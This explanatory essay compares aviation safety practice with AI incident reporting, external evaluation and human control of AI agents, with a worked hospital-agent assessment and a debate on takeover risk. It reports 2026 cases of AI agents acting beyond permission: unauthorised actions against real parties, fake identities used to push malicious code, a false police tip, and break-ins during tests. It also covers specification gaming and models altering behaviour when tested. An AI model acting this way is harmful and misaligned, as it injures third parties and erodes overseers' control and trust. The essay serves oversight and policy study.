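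The NTSB opened an investigation the day after the incident and sent the computers to their manufacturer, Thales, in France for examination. In its own analysis, Airbus identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributor and suggested that radiation had corrupted the computer's data. On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive requiring them to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes a further requirement that nobody put an affected ELAC back into a corrected aircraft.

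For most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft, airlines only had to reinstall the previous software, which took a few hours per aircraft. Some older aircraft needed different hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting. Airlines could move quickly because they keep records of which computer and software each aircraft carries, and because the older software was already proven in service. The Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, kept flying for more than four months between its two fatal accidents.

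The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026, did not name a probable cause. The aircraft had lost about 100 feet in smooth air, so turbulence is an unlikely cause. Eighteen passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The radiation explanation comes from Airbus, and some specialists doubt that the sun was responsible because solar activity that day was unremarkable. They suspect a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. The regulators could act before settling this because the older software was a safe choice in either case.

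### Reporting laws for AI

Developers of AI systems have only recently come under any legal duty to report incidents.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
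| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to a new state office | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The requirement in the second row starts late because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice makes "without undue delay" more precise. Developers who sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

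These laws mostly define an incident by its consequences. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition covers deaths and injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. Thresholds like these would have covered the crash of TWA 514 but not the near miss six weeks earlier.

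Public databases partly fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have built since 2020, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases mainly from news reports. Anyone can search them, but they contain little that companies have kept quiet. Their totals also depend on what journalists find interesting, so they are even less suitable than ASRS figures for calculating a failure rate.

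### Two AI incident reports from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which it had deliberately given AI agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge of approving it, who refused.

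AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. In its account, published a week later, AISI acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved and had no monitor watching the test as it ran. It also acknowledged that in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI has since tightened internet access, begun to introduce real-time monitoring and added checks that tasks are solvable.

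Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the filters were off, some of the tasks were misconfigured, and most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity. AISI does not know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent realised it was dealing with the real world.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported a wider range of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases included models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and models working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and notified the White House and each government agency involved.

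In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and submitted a tip, posing as a possible witness. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms. As with the A320's spoilers at Warsaw, the people who wrote the rules had not foreseen the situation.

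The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found it marked as spam, so no detective had wasted time on it, but they called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The criticism is fair, because the police could have removed the tip in July if they had known about it, and a more convincing one might have misled an investigation for weeks. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

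AI developers do have something similar to flight data, since they can store a transcript of everything an agent does, but searching the transcripts is harder. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. A second search covered 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. This search found no other case as serious, but a model that reviews transcripts from its own family may miss the same problems those models missed.

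OpenAI's disclosure thus prompted another organisation to look for the same problem, something no one could do for the crew of TWA 514. Anthropic also tried to spread the lessons. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their tests from the internet by default, state what the model may do, and monitor it as it works. Anthropic can refuse access to testers who do not comply, but it has no such influence over people who test a competitor's model.

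### Assessors inside Anthropic

The outside evaluator was METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, a consultancy, and was then in early discussions with several more organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic and the other companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

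The new terms are clearly better than the old ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they assessed the company for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, Anthropic can still remove confidential information but has no veto over the embedded team's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

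METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the team could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

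Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR also shares a building with employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close social ties to them, as METR discloses. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

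Anthropic published the terms a month after Gyges wrote, but they do not answer the point about authority, because they do not give assessors the standing of a bank supervisor, whom the bank cannot dismiss. Outside scrutiny can still be useful without legal force. For example, Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was preparing material for METR. Embedded assessors are best understood as a source of information for the public and for regulators, who would need powers of their own to act on it.

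### How the two systems compare

| | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | NASA collects reports and the NTSB investigates; neither makes or regulates aircraft | Developers mostly investigate themselves, with assessors they have invited |
| Legal protection | The FAA waives penalties for many honest mistakes | California protects employees who report serious dangers; no law waives penalties for reporting a mistake |
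| Shared data | A public database and published investigations | Company reports, news-based databases and confidential reports to governments |
| Power to withdraw | Regulators can ground a whole fleet | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn in the EU; SB 53 provides only for fines |

The biggest difference is independence. A developer that investigates itself decides which transcripts to search, what counts as minimal impact and when to publish. Self-investigation has some value, since Anthropic and AISI both disclosed embarrassing facts, but outsiders cannot tell what a less candid organisation has left out.

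Withdrawal should be technically easier for AI than for aircraft, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can switch every user to the previous version within hours. But the older model may have other faults, and customers may have built products that no longer work with it. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator that wants the option of an A320-style recall therefore has to require developers to keep a tested earlier version available and to know who is using which version.

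### Confidentiality, liability and thresholds

Companies object that detailed reports would expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident. ASRS deals with a similar worry by removing names, but this works less well for AI. Hundreds of airlines fly the same few types of aircraft, while only a handful of companies make the leading models, so a description of unusual behaviour might identify the company. A neutral body could receive the full report and publish only the hazard and the remedy. Anthropic came close to this in its October report, which left out the names of affected organisations and most technical details.

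Another objection is that a report can become evidence in a lawsuit. JustHelicopters' *Passengers sue Airbus after sudden altitude drop on JetBlue flight* describes a claim by three injured people, who allege that the flight control system was defective. Lawmakers could keep incident reports out of court, as American law does with the NTSB's reports, and still let injured people prove their case with other evidence. They should be more cautious about copying ASRS's waiver of penalties, which protects individuals who make honest mistakes. An engineer who accidentally leaves a test connected to the internet is in much the same position, but a company that knowingly releases a dangerous system is not. If the company could escape punishment by reporting the incident, it would have less reason to be careful.

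The hardest objection is about where to set the threshold for reporting. A law that counts only deaths and disasters misses the warnings that come before them. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act appears to have required Anthropic to report the false police tip. But requiring a report for every odd action would overwhelm the authorities, because an agent can take more actions in a day than a pilot does in a year.

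A list of reportable events, like the NTSB's, would help because it does not depend on how much harm followed. The list could include any case in which an agent acts on somebody else's system without permission, a monitor fails to detect a forbidden action, or an operator's stop command does not work. For the component that proposes airports, the pilot or the airline would report every proposal of a runway that is too short, including those the pilot rejected. Analysts could then group similar cases and investigate a sample, as NASA does, and send an alert as soon as one report reveals a hazard that other operators may share.

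## Assessing human control over a general-purpose AI agent

A general-purpose AI agent can attempt almost any job on a computer, whereas the component that proposes airports has only one. That component also needs a regulator's approval to fly, but usually no outside authority has to approve the use of an agent, so an organisation that wants one has to assess it alone. The following case and its numbers are invented, but the methods are those engineers apply to aircraft.

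Suppose a large European hospital has 3,000 outpatient appointments a day. Its appointment software receives referrals from family doctors, puts patients on waiting lists, books and cancels appointments, and sends text messages. Four engineers maintain it and are two years behind with requests from the clinics. They want an AI agent to change the code, test it and deploy each new version to the live system. The agent would make about 40 changes a week. It would have an internet connection and administrator access to the database, and an engineer would approve each deployment.

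### What people control and what could go wrong

Under the proposal, "a human approves every deployment". This doesn't cover commands that the agent sends directly to the database, which can alter thousands of records without any deployment. It also gives the engineers decisions that belong to doctors, such as whether to accept a change that shortens the average wait but lengthens the wait for patients with suspected cancer.

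Gaube and colleagues recommend documenting separately who does a task and who oversees it. In their example, emergency doctors use an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and clinical safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. The invented hospital also has a clinical safety officer, but the proposal fails the first step because it gives that person no duties.

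The assessors classify the worst effect by asking what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. If the software stops, everybody notices, and the clinics can work from printed lists for a few days. A silent error is more dangerous. A change meant to remove duplicate referrals might also delete genuine ones, and patients with cancer would wait for appointments that nobody had booked. Such errors can last for years. In 2023, staff at Newcastle's hospitals found about 24,000 unsent letters in their electronic records system, some dating from 2018. Several patients could die from a delay like that, so the assessors use aviation's highest class, "catastrophic". EASA would initially refuse any trained component in that class.

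They also mark which actions the hospital could not undo.

| Action | Can the hospital undo it? |
|---|---|
| Propose a change to the code | Yes, because nothing has happened yet |
| Deploy a new version | Yes, by reinstalling the old one, though its effects may remain |
| Alter appointment records | Only from a backup, which lacks later bookings |
| Send a message to a patient | **No** |
| Delete the backups | **No** |
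| Send patients' data outside the hospital | **No** |

### The evidence for the agent and its safeguards

The agent's developer reports high scores on programming tests, none of which used this hospital's software. A good score elsewhere can be badly misleading. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known when the prediction was needed.

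The engineers therefore give the agent 300 old requests on a copy of their own system. None of the changes it makes is dangerous, which supports a claim of fewer than 1 dangerous change in 100. At about 2,000 changes a year, that could still mean 20 dangerous changes a year. To show that there would be no more than one in a century, the engineers would need 600,000 changes without a dangerous one, or 300 years of requests. The result justifies continuing the assessment, but the hospital cannot depend on the agent's reliability alone.

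The fallback, restoring the database from a backup, does worse. The hospital copies its database every night but has never restored a copy. When the engineers test a restore on a spare server, it takes nine hours, and everything booked since the previous night is missing. The agent's administrator access also covers the backups, so one mistaken command could destroy both the data and the backups. Even a perfect backup would be little help against an error that nobody noticed for six weeks, because returning to the last good copy would erase all the bookings made since then.

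The assessors do not count the agent's own tests or the review by a second language model as independent checks. If the agent misunderstands which referrals are duplicates, its tests will contain the same misunderstanding. The proposal describes the second model's review of each change as an independent check, but both models come from the same developer, and models from one company often share errors.

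### The evidence about people

In the worst failure that people would notice, a new version starts cancelling appointments and texting 100 patients a minute. The hospital has the staff to phone 500 patients a day, so somebody has to stop the messages within five minutes. The assessors run six unannounced drills on the copy of the system, some at night. The slowest engineer takes an hour, mostly because nothing on the screen looks wrong, and by then 6,000 patients would have received a text. Better training might save ten minutes, which would not be nearly enough.

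The assessors test the engineers who review the agent's proposals by planting 30 harmful changes among them and blocking the planted changes from deployment. The engineers, who review eight changes a day between other jobs, catch 18 of the 30. At that rate, if the agent proposed 20 harmful changes a year, about eight would go live.

Nobody has planned for incident reports. The AI Act's high-risk list includes the triage of emergency patients but probably not appointment software, so the law may not require a report. The developer's contract doesn't require one. The hospital also deletes the agent's logs after 30 days, possibly before staff notice that referrals are missing. The assessors reject the proposal.

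### A narrower agent

The hospital keeps the same agent but removes its access to the live database, the backups and the internet. The agent can only propose changes, which a conventional program deploys after people approve them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each user or program only the access its task needs, a rule that computer security specialists call "least privilege".

The code the agent writes will still run on the live system, so the hospital restricts the appointment software as well as the agent. The software can no longer connect to outside addresses, and its messages go through a separate program that the agent cannot change. That program stops sending cancellations after 50 in an hour. If the slowest engineer again takes an hour to react, about 50 patients get a wrong message instead of 6,000.

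The most valuable addition is a short program that checks every night that each referral in the family doctors' own system has an appointment or a place on a waiting list. Every week, staff enter a test referral and leave it off the waiting list to confirm that the alarm works. Staff now learn of a lost referral within a day rather than after weeks or years, so the worst likely effect falls from catastrophic to major. The hospital should have had such a program anyway, since human programmers' mistakes also cause referrals to be lost.

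Each new version also runs for a week at one clinic, which has 90 appointments a day, before the other clinics get it. This staged release limits an early error to 3 per cent of patients, but it will not expose an error in a function that the first clinic never uses.

Reviewers now concentrate on the six or so changes a week that affect referrals, urgency, cancellations or patients' identities, and a conventional program blocks any other change that touches that code. The clinical safety officer decides on anything that alters urgency. In a new trial the reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, just enough to support a hit rate of 90 per cent. The agent also handles another 300 old requests, all of them about these protected functions, without a dangerous change. There are about 300 such changes a year, so the number of dangerous ones that go live each year should be no more than roughly:

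300 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.3.

That is about one every three years, compared with eight a year under the first proposal. The estimate assumes that reviewers catch the agent's real mistakes as reliably as they catch planted ones, which may be too optimistic.

| Step | As proposed | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Fails: omits database commands and clinical decisions | Passes: a named person for each decision |
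| Worst effect | Catastrophic | Major, as long as the nightly check works |
| Reliability | Too weak for a catastrophic failure | Acceptable for a trial, with the other safeguards |
| Fallback | Fails: nine hours, and up to a day's bookings lost | Passes: a monthly test restores all but the last few minutes within an hour |
| Independent checks | Fails: a similar model and the agent's own tests | Passes: a conventional program with separate data |
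| Takeover | Fails: 6,000 wrong messages | Passes: about 50 |
| Reviewers | Fails: 18 of 30 caught | Passes: 30 of 30 caught |
| Reporting | Fails: no duty, and logs kept for 30 days | Passes: a contract requires reports within three days, and logs last two years |

The hospital approves a three-month trial with one version of the model. The approval lapses if the developer changes the model or if the nightly alarm fails its weekly test. The engineers will save less time than they had hoped because reviews and drills now take up some of their time.

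### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Nobody can list everything that clinic staff might ask an agent to do, or all the text it might read in the process, as designers can list the speeds, weights and altitudes at which an aircraft will fly. Even after 300 successful requests, the next may involve a part of the software that none of the others touched. The hospital can limit what the agent does much more easily than what it encounters, so most of the improvements came from permissions and outside checks, and few came from more testing.

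The evidence also applies only until the developer replaces the model. If that happens every two months, the agent makes about 330 changes with each version, and a perfect record over that period supports only the claim that at most about 1 change in 110 is dangerous. By contrast, the A330 software that failed at Taipei had been used on 8.7 million flights. The hospital can pay the developer to keep an old version running, but that version's faults would remain.

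Aviation's failure limits are averages over a fleet, and they are useful because aircraft mostly fail one at a time. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same agent, and each loses its appointment system on one day in 500. If these failures are independent, about one hospital is without its system on any given day, and its neighbours can help. But a new national format for patient numbers might lead every copy of the agent to make the same mistake, and all 500 hospitals would then lose their systems together, even though the average failure rate is the same. Hospitals can reduce this danger by installing changes on different days.

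An agent can do harm even when every part is working, because it can find an unwanted way to do what somebody asked. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points by circling endlessly to hit the same targets, without finishing the race. An agent asked to reduce the number of patients waiting over 18 weeks might change the code so that a patient's waiting time restarts whenever they reschedule. The nightly check would not detect this, since every patient would still be on a list. Somebody has to ask what else could satisfy the request, which is a different exercise from listing the parts that could break.

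Fault trees based on random faults can also underestimate the risk from an agent that pursues a goal, because the agent may keep trying different approaches when a barrier stops it. Even if the barrier stops 99 per cent of random faults, an agent that makes 100 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. The hospital should therefore suspend the agent after the first forbidden attempt and find out why it happened.

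Finally, models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in a lecture (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for an aircraft.

### Whether familiar engineering is enough

The controls that made the hospital's proposal acceptable are all familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such controls can be enough for advanced AI in general, without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and say that people can let AI become more capable without letting it become more powerful. They contrast this with the "superintelligence view", whose proponents doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power and concentrate on giving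 them the right goals.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones. If a person had to approve every action, they expect that the approval would become a rubber stamp or the product would lose out to a less safe competitor. They call deception by AI "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect it. They exclude military AI and describe what they consider the median outcome, not a certainty.

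Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, both think that human control may fail as systems become more capable. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto in a series Hinton hosted. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton comparing human control of such systems to a five-year-old having to supervise "an extremely tough adult". Hinton also argued that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

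Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people who want to stop them are powerless. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he considers this "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible. Speaking as a private citizen, he told an interviewer that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These figures are personal judgements, since there are no past takeovers to count. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this risk as "speculative", meaning that further research might show it to be zero.

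The two sides also disagree about how well people are preparing. Narayanan sums up readiness for catastrophic risks in his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, as "We have work to do but we're on track." When Christiano joined the OpenAI board in September, he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). The International AI Safety Report 2026 gives a more modest reason for doubt, which is that it found a gap between models' performance in evaluations and their performance after release.

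### The premises in dispute

The most important disagreement is over whether AI alone will far outperform people who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will do so in relatively few real-world tasks. They do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a supervisor with good tools can keep up with the agent.

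Recent evidence has weakened this premise. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, so success there does not refute the predictions about elections and persuasion.

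Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano expects people to soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and to depend on AI to review AI. The hospital could face a small version of this problem. If the agent's code became too complicated for the engineers, they would catch fewer planted errors, and the hospital would have to withdraw its approval. The limits on messages and access would still work, because they do not require anyone to understand the code.

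The sides also dispute whether good behaviour in minor tasks predicts it in important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would never be given such work. This argument is good for clumsy systems but much weaker for a model that can tell when the stakes are low and behave well only then. Their answer to that case depends on engineers detecting the deception. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence.

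Narayanan and Kapoor also work from the premise that the risks come mainly from deployment, and that deployment is slow in dangerous fields because of regulation and caution. Christiano worries about what could happen inside AI companies before deployment. The incidents that AISI and Anthropic reported in 2026 partly support his view, because they occurred during tests and internal use. A hospital that can refuse to deploy an agent still has no say over what developers run in their own data centres.

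Finally, they disagree about incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving car unit, which had worse safety records or cultures, failed. They expect companies to take care when regulation holds them responsible for their accidents. Christiano fears a "race to the bottom" in which each developer assumes somebody else will build the system anyway, and he wants development to slow until there is a reliable way to slow it further. Both may be right, because regulators can take away a company's licence after its car kills a pedestrian, but no fine could make up for an AI takeover.

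A reader can reject Narayanan and Kapoor's premises and still accept some of their policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says that people cannot control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct.

### Two responses from autumn 2026

Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft, for consultation in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule.

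That ranking addresses the danger of an agent pursuing its goal too hard, but training may not produce a model that follows the rule in the developer's code of conduct. The hospital can test this by giving the agent requests that it cannot complete within its permissions and counting how often it stops and reports the problem. If the agent sometimes looks for another way to complete them, the hospital should not count the rule as a safeguard.

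Two groups that advise the European Commission conclude in *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026) that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". Yet most of their remedies are familiar: continuous monitoring, independent evaluation, and reports of failures and near misses. The groups agree with Christiano that present safeguards are inadequate, but they would mostly strengthen the kinds of control that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, which a hospital with four engineers cannot do itself.

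The advisers would let lower-risk uses proceed faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Sorting deployments this way is better than sorting them by type of software. The hospital's two designs use the same agent for the same appointments, but the first could have deleted the backups and texted 6,000 patients before anyone stopped it.
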